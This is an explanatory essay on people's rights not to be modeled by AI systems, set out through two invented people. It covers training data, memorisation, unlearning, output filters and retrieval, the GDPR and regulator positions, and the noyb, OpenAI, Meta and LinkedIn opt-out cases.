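# Individual rights not to be modeled by AI, and what they would do to AI capabilities

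## What it means for an AI system to model a person

An AI system models a person when it can produce facts about that particular person's life, guesses about their circumstances, or an image or recording that passes for them. Since chatbots and image generators came into wide use in the early 2020s, people have been asking the companies behind them to stop. Some want developers to exclude their data from training. Others want developers to remove information about them from a finished model, or want to forbid copies of their face and voice. A person-level opt-out is a request by one named individual that an AI developer not use, keep or reproduce information about them. No law grants a general "right not to be modeled". The phrase covers several narrower claims that affect different parts of a system.

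The benefit of such a request to the person, and the loss to everyone else, depend a good deal on who makes it. Two invented people, both living in the European Union, illustrate this. Ilse Maron is a physiotherapist whose name appears on a few dozen web pages: her clinic's staff list, charity run results, a planning objection that gives her home address, and a local newspaper report on the bankruptcy of a café she once ran. Anders Krol was health minister for four years. Many thousands of pages name him, including news reports, the parliamentary record, encyclopedia entries and the findings of an inquiry into a hospital contract he signed. There are also hours of video of him speaking.

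### How a person gets into a system

Both enter as training data, the text, images, audio and video from which a model learns. A language model (the kind of model behind a chatbot) learns by repeatedly predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text. According to *Large language models and data protection*, by the campaign group Privacy International, automated programs download whatever they can reach on news sites, blogs and social media, and developers add public collections such as Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of the web. What users type into a chatbot can end up in a model too.

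Nobody in this process picks Maron out, and a few dozen web pages about someone are plenty to get that person into a training collection. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) traces how personal information enters one public collection, DataComp CommonPool, which contains 12.8 billion images with captions. Someone, often not the person concerned, uploads information about a person to a website, and an archive copies the website. The makers of the collection extract a table of image links and captions from the archive, and a developer downloads the images and trains a model on them. Hong and colleagues found credit card and passport numbers in CommonPool and estimate that it contains at least 136,000 images of résumés. They also estimate that the software its makers used to blur faces missed at least 100 million of them. Text collections have the same problem.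 *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) reports substantial numbers of birthdays, email addresses and home addresses in C4, a filtered 305-gigabyte collection that many developers have used.

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. The weights contain no page about a given person that anyone could find and delete, which is the main technical difference between a language model and a search engine. Google keeps an index that links words to documents, so it can honour a removal request by deleting an entry. Staufer (2025) explains in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that a language model holds statistical associations spread across its weights, without direct links to the pages they came from. Staufer writes a fact about a person as a triple (h, p, v) of a human subject, a property and a value, such as (Anders Krol, occupation, politician).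 On this definition, a model holds personal data about Krol if it has learned the association well enough for someone to recover it by prompting.

Memorisation is a model's retention of specific training content or facts, which can then appear in its outputs. It can be verbatim, so that the right prompt produces an exact email address, or approximate, so that the same fact appears in different words. Staufer tested 15 models on facts about 200 people and found that memorisation increases with a person's web presence and the model's size. Information about Krol is therefore almost certainly in the weights of any large model. There may be very little about Maron, but verbatim memorisation is more likely for rare strings that appear without context, so a model could still retain a stray number or address of hers. A model with little information about her may also invent details, which gives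 her a different grievance.

Image, video and voice generators learn from pictures and recordings in much the same way. A generator whose training data held many captioned photographs of Krol can probably draw him when a user types his name. It probably can't do that for Maron, but a user can upload a photograph of her for the system to work from. It can be impossible to tell from outside which route was used. A fashion model wrote in The Interline that her likeness had turned up in places she had never agreed to, and that she could not tell whether an image generator had trained on enough pictures of her or somebody had uploaded one of her old shoots. Leaving her pictures out of training would have helped only in the first case. In both cases, *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) points out, people still attribute the imitation to a person who has no control over it.

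A system can also model someone who never appeared in its training data. It can do this through retrieval, which means fetching documents, such as web pages, while it answers instead of relying on its weights alone. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent (a model that can run searches and act on the results) and gave it little more than a person's name and affiliation. It compiled profiles that were over 90% accurate, each within ten minutes and for less than three dollars. Such an agent can look up some details directly, such as a phone number. It has to infer others. For example, a blogger who complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on her commute probably lives in Melbourne. Still other details appear in no single source, and the agent finds them by combining several harmless ones.

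The agent doesn't need a name to start from. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), agents received descriptions drawn from people's posts, without the names, and identified many of those people by searching the web. This probably exposes someone like Maron more than anything in the model's weights does.

### The four points at which an opt-out can act

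A developer who wants to honour Maron's request can change what data is collected, the model's weights, what the model outputs or what it retrieves. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) argues that such operations must be kept distinct, because deleting a record, changing a model and blocking an answer have different results and need different tests.

At the collection stage, the developer leaves material about Maron out of the training data. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) argues that nobody can opt out every copy of a copyrighted work that is all over the internet, and that opting out achieves nothing once a model has trained on the work. Both points also apply to material about people. The usual opt-out tool is robots.txt, a file that tells automated crawlers which parts of a site to leave alone. The site's owner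 writes it, so Maron has no say over what the local newspaper puts in its file. Training data may also include copies made before a site restricted crawlers. CommonPool draws on web snapshots from 2014 to 2022, and Hong and colleagues note that many sites began to restrict AI crawlers only after that.

Acting on the weights means machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had never been in its training set. The developer specifies a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, the data whose influence should be kept. Retraining from scratch on only the retain set would achieve this exactly, but it is very expensive for a large model, so most methods approximate the result by adjusting the existing weights.

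An output filter is a check outside the weights that blocks or changes what a system generates about a person. It might withhold an answer that puts Maron's name next to a street address, or refuse to draw Krol. The information stays in the weights, where a cleverly worded prompt may still reach it. The filter also needs a suppression list, which is a stored list of people who have opted out that the developer checks data or outputs against. The company therefore has to keep a record of Maron to honour her opt-out, including some record of her face if the filter is to recognise it.

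At the retrieval stage, the developer stops the system from fetching or using pages about Maron and deletes any copies from its indexes, caches and memory. Xu and colleagues warn that these stores can restore information after a developer has changed the model. A model with no trace of Maron in its weights could still read her address off the planning objection. Inference is harder to block than lookup because the pages it draws on may not mention her name. Legal rights are also hard to apply to inference. *Privacy by proxy*, published by the IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists, notes that rights such as access and objection begin only once a company recognises someone as a person whose data it handles, and that companies generally have no duty to guess whom their systems' inferences might affect.

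### The rights people invoke

The most developed claims come from European data-protection law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), includes a right to erasure (Article 17) and a right to object (Article 21). The right to erasure lets people have their personal data deleted, subject to exceptions that include freedom of expression. The right to object lets them make an organisation stop using their data unless it shows compelling grounds. This right is narrower than a free choice to opt out, because the person must object "on grounds relating to his or her particular situation" and the article applies only to some legal bases for using data. One of these is legitimate interest, which allows use without consent if the person's interests do not outweigh the organisation's.

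AI developers often rely on legitimate interest as their legal basis for training, but whether they may do so is disputed. On 21 October 2026 the EU's member states agreed on a text that would allow it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reports that the text keeps the right to object for all AI uses, whatever the legal basis. It is not yet law, and the European Parliament will probably not fix its position until February 2027. The privacy group noyb, in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* (2026), criticises this safeguard, describing the right to object under Article 21 as an opt-out "in specific cases" that would have applied anyway.

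A claim to be removed from a trained model is mostly a claim that the rights to erasure and objection extend to the model. Krol has something to erase if the weights contain personal data about him, but may not if they contain only statistics about words. Regulators disagree about what models contain. According to Staufer, the data-protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark hold that language models do not store personal data, while the European Data Protection Board holds that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous".

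A likeness right is a legal right to control the use of one's face, body or voice. It comes from a different body of law and concerns imitation. The *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would give every individual the right to authorise digital replicas of themselves. A digital replica is a realistic computer-generated imitation of an identifiable person's voice or appearance. Donaldson (2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the bill unanimously on 18 June. The bill targets people who put unauthorised replicas before the public and products made mainly to produce them. It does not target training a general-purpose model on someone's photographs.

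Even someone who could use all of these rights at once would have no general right to stop AI systems from holding information and drawing conclusions about them.

### What Maron and Krol might ask for

Maron doesn't want a chatbot to give her address to a stranger who types in her name, and she would like the café bankruptcy to stop coming up when people look her up. She may also want a guarantee that nobody can turn her staff photograph into an obscene image. She is the typical claimant, if search engines are any guide. Staufer cites figures showing that Google receives about 47,000 requests a month to remove links from results for a person's name, and that 84% come from private individuals. The public would lose very little if a developer granted everything she asked. The difficulty is practical, because changing a model's weights would not stop a chatbot from finding her details through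 a web search or a user from uploading her photograph.

Krol's requests are more mixed. He might ask for his home address to stay out of answers, for the same reason as Maron, or ask to stop a fake video in which he recommends a diet pill. Few people would object to either request. But he might also want models to contain nothing about the inquiry into the hospital contract, or nothing about him at all. A user who asks how the country's health service came to buy that equipment would then get a worse answer, or a wrong one.

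Some argue that the right must reach the trained model, because a person gains little if a company deletes its copy of their data but keeps selling a model trained on it. A more cautious position limits rights to the dataset and the output, where a company can find the person's information and show that it has acted. People concerned mainly about replicas want control over the use of their face and voice, whatever the weights contain. The last view rejects an individual veto over what information models contain, because facts about people, especially people like Krol, are part of what the public needs to know.

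## The view that the right must reach the trained model

Suppose a developer agrees to Ilse Maron's request and deletes the newspaper report on her café's bankruptcy from its training data. The model it trained last year stays the same. If that model learned about the bankruptcy, it can still produce the story for anyone who types in her name. People who want her right to apply to the trained model think the deletion does very little for her, because strangers use the model and never see the dataset.

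Supporters of this view also argue that a right that ended when training began would usually expire before its owner could use it, because most people find out that a company trained on their data only after the training is over, if at all. Such a right would also reward companies for training quickly, since a company that had collected data unlawfully could escape the right by training on the data before anyone complained.

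noyb (2025) has asked a regulator to make OpenAI adjust its model after ChatGPT produced false statements about a man. The legal scholar Douwe Korff (2024) has pressed European regulators for clearer limits on training with scraped data. Two official bodies go part of the way with them: the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, and the French regulator CNIL. In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) and CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), both accept that a person's rights can apply to a trained model, but both let the cost and difficulty of changing it limit what the person gets.

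### From an objection to erasure

Maron's route to erasure starts with the right to object in Article 21 of the GDPR. If the developer relies on legitimate interest, she can use this right at any time, including after training. Her grounds have to be particular to her, so a general dislike of AI probably wouldn't be enough. But if a former patient had been following her, a chatbot that gave out her address would put her in a danger that most people who object to a planning application don't face. Her objection to the bankruptcy story is weaker but still personal, because the café closed years ago and patients who look up her clinic read about it before they meet her.

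The burden then moves to the developer, which must stop using the data unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for legal claims. This test is harder to pass than the original one for legitimate interest, because evenly balanced interests are no longer enough for the developer to continue.

It is hard to think of a compelling reason to keep a physiotherapist's home address. The developer could justify training on text in general by saying that a capable model needs a great deal of it, but that reason hardly depends on her address. The developer would have a much better case if Anders Krol objected to the use of the hospital inquiry's findings, because it could point to the public's interest in them.

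Subject to exceptions, Article 17 requires a company to delete a person's data without undue delay if the person has objected under Article 21 and the company has no overriding legitimate grounds for processing it. It also requires deletion of data the company has processed unlawfully, even if the person hasn't objected. Under Article 19, the company must then notify anyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. For a downloadable model, that might include every business that runs a copy.

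The developer may reply that it can't find her. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company that has no need to identify the people in its data doesn't have to gather extra information just to answer requests. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) explain that such a company is exempt from Articles 15 to 20 unless the person supplies identifying details. Those articles cover erasure but not the right to object, so on paper the developer still has to respect Maron's objection even if it can't find her. She can also help it search, for instance by sending the addresses of web pages that name her.

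In its *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises OpenAI in the EU, describes how the company handled one such objection. A person who had complained to the Dutch regulator wanted to know what OpenAI had trained on, and later objected to the use of their data for training. OpenAI answered that its training data has no index by person. It said it could search for a verified identifier, such as an email address, but that this would not find every mention of someone. It searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing. It then promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account.

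The record contains no promise about models that OpenAI had already trained. The complainant did not write back, and the regulator closed the case in May 2025, almost two years after the original request. A person in Maron's position would likewise have had some protection from the next model but none from the current one.

### When a model counts as anonymous

Maron's objection can apply to the weights only if they contain personal data, because the GDPR does not cover anonymous information. The EDPB's 2024 opinion, requested by the Irish regulator, leaves regulators to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

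Under the EDPB's test, a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data by querying it, intentionally or not. It asks regulators to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and the time and money an attempt would take. A model might therefore pass if only a company's employees can use it, but fail if its weights are published for download.

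The likelihood must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a model that has retained nothing about almost everyone still fails the test if a realistic attack recovers one person's address. CNIL considers that large language models trained on public sources are generally not anonymous, because they can provide information about people, especially public figures. If a model can recount Krol's career, the GDPR applies to it, which helps Maron indirectly because she does not have to prove that point again. She still needs some sign that the model holds data about her.

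The EDPB also holds that a model's weights can contain personal data, even though they are numbers. In its view, information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, and personal data may be "absorbed" in a model's parameters. It also counts inaccurate data that a model has inferred statistically as personal data. Some models cannot be anonymous because of their purpose, such as a generator fine-tuned on one person's recordings to mimic their voice. The Hamburg regulator disagrees that the weights of language models contain personal data.

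Korff's work concerns the definitions and exceptions on which all this depends. In 2024 he commented on the EDPB's draft guidelines on legitimate interest, which discussed whether someone could infer sensitive information from data, regardless of the company's intentions. He argued that the draft was not clear enough, particularly about scraped data used to train AI. This matters because the GDPR prohibits using sensitive data, such as data about health or political opinions, unless one of its listed exceptions applies, and legitimate interest is not one of them.

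Lawgent, the law firm that commissioned Korff's latest paper, summarizes it in *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026). According to the summary, he welcomes the withdrawal of a proposal to change the definition of personal data, which was part of the Digital Omnibus, the EU's pending package of amendments. He also warns that attempts to revive the proposal continue. A narrower definition could take many models outside the GDPR even if their weights stayed the same.

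California has settled part of this question by statute. Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the California Consumer Privacy Act to clarify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems capable of outputting it. A company therefore can't escape the act merely because nobody can read a name in its model's weights. But the act would give a Californian in Maron's position limited help, because its right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the consumer, and its definition of personal information excludes much that is publicly available. The act might cover what she had typed into a chatbot, but probably not the newspaper report.

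### What unlawful training means for later use

A developer that had no valid legal basis for training can face action by regulators as well as requests from individuals. The EDPB says regulators can fine the developer, restrict its use of the data, or make it erase the part of the dataset it processed unlawfully. If partial erasure isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model. The order must be proportionate, and regulators may consider the risk to people, the technical and financial feasibility of a measure, and whether the developer could fix the problem by retraining.

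Without such an order, the effect of unlawful training on later use depends on whether the model still contains personal data. If it does and the developer then runs it, the unlawful training counts against the developer's claim to a legitimate interest in doing so. Another company that adopts the model can't rely only on not having scraped the data itself. It has to make its own checks, which should cover where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement.

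If the developer has made the model truly anonymous before anyone uses it, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation and that the unlawful training does not affect its later use. The developer has to demonstrate anonymity, and the EDPB says a "mere assertion" is not enough. Regulators can also still punish the original training. These limits make the exemption less of an escape route than supporters of the view may fear. A company that has met the test has also removed most of what Maron complained about.

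The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, accepts premises of this view without accepting its conclusion. In *GDPR preconditions for generative AI* (2025), it found that the vast majority of generative models fall short on lawfulness. Developers had scraped almost everything publicly accessible on the internet, including sensitive data about people who had not made it public themselves. The regulator still concluded that it is "not inherently unlawful" for Dutch and European organisations to continue using these models.

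### Opting out before collection

The EDPB's guidelines on web scraping cover the earlier stage, before Maron's data has reached a model. The EDPB adopted them for public consultation on 7 July 2026, so the final version may differ. In paragraph 60, the EDPB acknowledges that, with current techniques, personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training.

The EDPB counts this against developers, rather than excusing them from doing the impossible. The paragraph is part of its account of how scraping affects people, and the greater that effect, the less likely it is that a company can rely on legitimate interest. On this reasoning, a developer that can't remove people later needs a stronger justification, or better safeguards, before it takes their data.

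The EDPB suggests, as one safeguard, an opt-out list that opens before collection begins. Maron could give a developer the details that identify her on particular websites, and the developer would leave out her material on those sites. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB also suggests that companies could choose to offer people a right to object in advance. It says an unconditional opt-out goes further than Article 21, so Maron would not have to explain her particular situation. The opinion also suggests a delay between collecting a dataset and using it, to give people time to act.

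A company can adopt these measures to strengthen its case for legitimate interest, but the guidelines don't require every developer to keep such a list. Maron would also have to know that the list existed, and go through the same process with other developers. The EDPB separately proposes that companies exclude personal data collected from websites when people can't reasonably be aware that the sites are freely accessible, and says this could include a register in which anyone can look up a name and address. That might cover the planning objection without any request from her.

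In one EDPB example, a company gathers many publicly available voice recordings to build and sell a voice generator, and takes no additional measures to protect the training data or limit malicious reuse. The EDPB says this company cannot rely on legitimate interest. It says a text-model developer generally could if it used only material people have manifestly made public, excluded copyrighted content, limited memorisation, restricted harmful outputs and helped people exercise their rights. Much of what a web crawler finds about Maron would not meet the first of these conditions, because other people published it.

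### When a company has to retrain

CNIL regards retraining as the most effective response to a request made after a model has been trained, because retraining on a corrected dataset removes the person's data from the model itself. A developer that still has its training data can handle several requests in one periodic retraining. The GDPR normally gives the developer a month to respond to a request, and up to two months more if requests are complex or numerous. If the next retraining would come too late, CNIL suggests using output filters in the meantime.

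CNIL decides case by case whether a developer must retrain a model, weighing the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure would cause against the feasibility and cost of changing the model. If a public figure asks for erasure from a large language model that correctly describes the functions they hold, the developer may in principle refuse because retraining is expensive. But if an insurance model reveals details of the financial settlement of someone's claim, the company must in principle offer a solution. By this reasoning, Krol could not make a developer retrain a large model to remove his years as minister, but Maron could expect some remedy for her address.

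The person would first have to help the developer establish that the model holds her data. CNIL says a developer can ask her for the prompts she thinks reveal it, and recommends that developers have their own procedure for querying a model about a person. They also need to check whether an answer came from the model or from a web search, which retraining would not affect. If the developer can show that it can't identify her in the model, it can tell her so, but it should let her provide more information.

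Under this guidance, one private person's request probably could not force a developer to retrain a large language model immediately. Maron would likely get a filter now and have her data removed before the next scheduled training. CNIL warns that companies may later have to grant requests they can refuse today, if techniques for finding and removing data improve.

### The cases against OpenAI

noyb has tried to turn the legal argument into orders against a developer. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian regulator on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date and said that correction was not possible. It could only block certain prompts, as heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* later recounted. Fortune (2024) carried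 the reply from noyb's side: "The technology has to follow the legal requirements, not the other way around."

The harm was far greater in the case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number of sons. In March 2025 noyb asked Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model to produce accurate results about him. noyb relied on the GDPR's principle that personal data must be accurate, and also suggested a fine.

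Holmen's case is a good argument against a right that covers only the dataset. Presumably no web page contained the murder story, so OpenAI could not have prevented the story by deleting a page from the training data. For the same reason, the case fits erasure poorly. CNIL points out that a model can generate false statements about someone from correlations it learned from other data, in which case the weights may contain no particular falsehood to remove. Noyb requested a change in how the model answers questions about Holmen, which is closer to correction than to erasure.

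ChatGPT has since stopped repeating the story. noyb links the change to web search, which lets the chatbot look people up instead of relying on the model alone. According to an account published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, noyb and Holmen still worry that the model retains false information about him. If they are right, the falsehood could return when someone uses the model without web search.

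noyb also had to argue about which regulator should decide. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, the regulator in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases, which for OpenAI means Ireland. noyb directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company and argued that its Dublin office had no substantial power over the model, so that Norway could act.

That question of competence has already undone the best-known penalty in this area, the €15 million fine that the Italian regulator, the Garante, imposed on OpenAI in a decision announced in December 2024. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reported that the Garante had found that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and breached its duties of transparency. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March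 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026.

The court annulled the Garante's order on jurisdictional grounds, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the court held that the Garante had lost competence in February 2024, when the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish establishment, nine months before the Italian decision. The Garante had argued that it could still punish earlier infringements, but the court held that the file should have gone to Ireland, where ADVANT Nctm expects the allegations to be taken up. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique on *European Law Blog*, finds the court's reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive and warns that it leaves an enforcement gap for the period when ChatGPT launched.

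The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) observed, just after the annulment, that no other European regulator had published a final decision on that period. By its account, regulators had more success when they pressed companies without imposing a final penalty. OpenAI introduced a training opt-out within weeks of a temporary Italian ban in 2023. Meta paused its training on Europeans' public posts for almost a year and improved its objection process, and X agreed to stop using EU users' public posts to train its Grok chatbot.

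Those results concern what companies collect and how they treat people before training. They do not establish that a company must remove a person from a model it has already trained. The Italian fine would not have established this even if it had stood, because the Garante's complaint about training was that OpenAI lacked a legal basis for it.

### Whether a filter can satisfy the right

Regulators who say that models can contain personal data also accept output filters, which leave that data in the weights. The EDPB lists such filters among the measures that can reduce a deployed model's impact on people. A critic can fairly ask in what sense a right reaches the model if a company can satisfy it without changing the model.

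The EDPB lists filters as "mitigating measures", which can help a company justify its use of everybody's data under legitimate interest. It adds that companies should not confuse these measures with what the GDPR already requires of them. Even if filters help a developer pass the general balancing test for legitimate interest, the developer still has to deal with Maron's own objection. Filters also don't settle whether the weights are anonymous, because the EDPB wants regulators to consider what someone could extract with direct access to the model.

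This reply does not work against CNIL, which accepts filters as a response to individual requests for correction, objection or erasure if retraining would be disproportionate and the company demonstrates that the filter is effective and that users can't get around it. CNIL also prefers general rules that stop a system from producing personal data to a list of people who have opted out, since the list needs protection and its effect on outputs could help an attacker work out who is on it. In its scraping guidelines, the EDPB similarly says that if sensitive data appears in a model's output, the company should block it immediately and consider unlearning in the longer term.

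So the critic is right about what most people would get today. The view still matters for what the developer owes after it installs the filter. If Maron's right extends to the weights, the filter is a substitute only as long as deletion is disproportionate, and the developer must reconsider her request when it retrains or when better methods arrive. If the right stops at the output, the developer owes her nothing more. Maron would notice little difference while the model stayed behind the developer's filter, but she would notice a good deal if the developer published the weights or someone stole them, because whoever ran the model next could leave the filter out.

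## The view that rights should stop at the dataset and the output

On the opposing view, a developer has no obligations to Ilse Maron over its model's weights, with or without a filter, because the weights are numbers that nobody can read and contain no information about her. Under this view, she has rights only over stored text that names her and anything a chatbot tells a stranger about her.

The fullest legal defence of this view is *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data-protection regulator, the HmbBfDI. Lawyers such as Mikołaj Barczentewicz take a similar position. Industry groups have mostly made the more practical argument that companies need a secure legal basis for training, with the right to object as one of the safeguards.

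### Patterns instead of records

The Hamburg argument starts with how a language model handles text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are usually shorter than a word, and replaces each with a number. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". During training the model learns how these pieces relate, for instance that "ller" probably follows "Mü" more often than "he" does (as in "Mühe", German for "effort"). The regulator regards this as a fact about German, not about anyone called Mia Müller.

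It then compares tokens with things the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each points to a particular person or to something connected with that person. A library card number is just digits, but the library's database links it to a reader. Hamburg finds no such link in a token or in the mathematical relations between tokens, so it sees no need to ask how easily someone could identify the person.

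The argument about tokens is weaker than it seems. A word processor also stores Maron's address as numbers that mean nothing individually, and the file still contains her address. The regulator's better argument is that learning from a text differs from storing it. A stored file can be turned back into the original, with a key if it's encrypted, but no key can turn a model back into its training set. Denmark's regulator reasons similarly, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregate conclusions. But Maron's complaint depends on someone being able to recover only one address, not the whole training set.

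Researchers have extracted personal details from models. Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) replies that a plausible detail may match the training data by coincidence, and that an attacker needs the training data to check. One research team put the cost of its attack at about $200, but the authority objects that this covers only the 25 million queries, not the expertise, the working time or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. Under EU case law, a means of identification counts only if it is lawful and doesn't take disproportionate effort, and the authority thinks these attacks might fail both tests.

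This reply is more convincing for Maron than for Anders Krol. A stranger might well need an elaborate attack to extract Maron's address from the weights, but anyone can ask the model which offices Krol held, and a correct answer is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a position in between. In its view, whether a model holds personal data depends on whether anyone using it in a given application is reasonably likely to enter a prompt that would identify a person. The same model might hold personal data about Krol when it runs a public chatbot, but not when a factory uses it to sort maintenance reports. This approach is harder to apply than either simple answer, but it fits the legal test of "reasonably likely" means rather well.

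### Rights over outputs

If the Hamburg regulator is right, people still have enforceable rights. In its example, someone types their own name into a company's chatbot and gets false information. That person can ask the company for access to the data, for correction and, where the conditions apply, for erasure, at least for the system's inputs and outputs. These rights apply against whoever is responsible for the system, which can include a bank or local authority that runs a chatbot on somebody else's model.

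Supporters can fairly say that this puts the right where the harm occurs. Maron is harmed when a former patient reads her address on a screen, not by a number in a data centre. The harm is the same if the chatbot got the address from a web search, and a right over outputs covers both cases. It also suits Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer, because he doesn't have to prove that the weights contain the story to demand that the system stop producing it.

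Hamburg also concludes that a developer is answerable for training a model unlawfully, but that another organisation may still lawfully use the model. A hospital, for example, would not have to switch off its software because of how its supplier trained it. The drawback is that the developer can keep selling the unlawfully trained model.

Published weights are the hardest case for this view. The regulator wants every organisation that runs a model to use the developer's safeguards and add its own, including filters against extraction. This could work for companies, but it does little about a private individual who runs a downloaded model at home, since the GDPR does not apply to purely personal activities. Asking organisations to guard against the extraction of personal data from a model that supposedly holds none is also somewhat inconsistent. The regulator notices this and says it remains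 doubtful whether the extracted records are personal data.

### Article 11 and the problem of finding people

Even if a developer loses the argument about weights, it can resist a request under Article 11 of the GDPR, which spares it from gathering extra information just to identify the people in its data.

A developer that trains on web text wants the model to learn language and general facts. It has no reason to work out whether the Ilse Maron in a list of race results is the same person as the one who objected to a planning application. To answer every possible request, it would have to sort billions of pages by person and tell namesakes apart, perhaps by asking for identity documents. A law meant to protect privacy would then require developers to build an index of the population.

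The developer must be able to show that it cannot identify the person, and must tell them so if possible. Article 11 leaves the right to object in place, but Article 12(2) lets the developer refuse even an objection if it can show the same thing.

Article 11 gives a developer a much stronger exemption for the weights than for the dataset, because the exemption ends once a person supplies enough detail to be found. If Maron sends the web address of the newspaper report, the developer can find that page in its stored text and delete it, but the address is little help in finding her in the weights. Someone who thinks her rights should end at the dataset can therefore accept, for the sake of argument, that a model contains personal data and still say that the law doesn't oblige a company to look for her there.

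### What Meta and LinkedIn offer

The largest European opt-outs control what goes into training but do not affect finished models. In 2024, Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to train its language model on public content adults had shared on Facebook and Instagram in the EU. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta to report to DPC on AI-model training* (2025), Meta paused after the DPC found problems, and came back with a revised plan the following year. Training began on 27 May 2025.

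Meta notified users inside the two apps that they could fill in a form to object to the use of their public posts. The DPC notes that Meta never planned to use private posts. Meta offers a separate form to people without an account, because users post about them too, but they don't see the in-app notifications and have to hear about the form some other way. Meta has warned that after someone objects, it may still use a public photograph or caption in which another user shows or mentions them.

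On 23 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a German consumer association's request to stop Meta's training before it started. After the brief review that urgent proceedings allow, the court thought Meta could rely on legitimate interest, partly because the data was already public and users could object. The case concerned whether training could begin, so the decision does not cover removing somebody from a model afterwards.

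LinkedIn told the DPC of a similar plan in March 2025 and began training in early November. The DPC says members can turn off the use of their data in their account settings or submit an objection form. After the DPC raised concerns, LinkedIn cut the range of data it would use, excluded members under 18 and added filters for sensitive information, according to the Open Legal Blog Archive's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI training* (2025). LinkedIn also had to report within five months on how well these measures worked. The DPC did not formally approve the plan.

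At both companies, an objection applies only to future training. A member who turns off LinkedIn's setting today keeps their data out of the next model but doesn't change the one LinkedIn trained last year. Maron could keep her own profile and public posts out of future models, but neither opt-out covers the newspaper report or the planning objection, which are on other people's websites.

These arrangements came out of talks, which limits their value as precedents. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a review of the regulator's supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, describes that supervision as voluntary, distinct from formal inquiries, and meant to influence a product before the company starts to process data. The regulator can get a clearer form or a longer notice period this way, probably much faster than through litigation. But a change made during talks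 is not a ruling on what Article 21 requires, so nobody else can cite it as one.

### Two versions of the right to object

The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would put part of this practice into the GDPR. As proposed, its new Article 88c would allow companies to rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI systems, subject to safeguards including an unconditional right to object.

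With an "unconditional" right to object, Maron could have objected simply because she dislikes AI, which is probably not enough under Article 21, and the developer would have had to stop using her data whatever grounds it had for continuing. Krol could have done the same, at least on paper, and the public's interest in the hospital inquiry would not have been a reason to refuse him.

The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, first rejected the article. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that their draft of 15 April 2026 explicitly opposed it. Among critics on the business side, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained in June that much of the reform had moved into recitals, the explanatory passages of a law, which are not binding in the way its articles are. In September,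 however, a leaked text from Ireland, which held the Council's presidency, revived the idea as Article 88bis, and EU ambassadors agreed a version of it on 21 October.

Article 88bis keeps legitimate interest as a basis for developing and operating AI but replaces the unconditional right with a reference to Article 21. Stroebele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that negotiators added the reference only in the last compromise text, after several countries had asked for it.

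noyb's complaint that the reference adds nothing is right for training under legitimate interest. If the text covers every legal basis, as Cornelißen reports, it would also give people a right to object where a company relies on consent or a contract, which Article 21 doesn't normally do. That would be a real addition, though a small one, because developers who scrape the web seldom have consent or a contract with the people they scrape.

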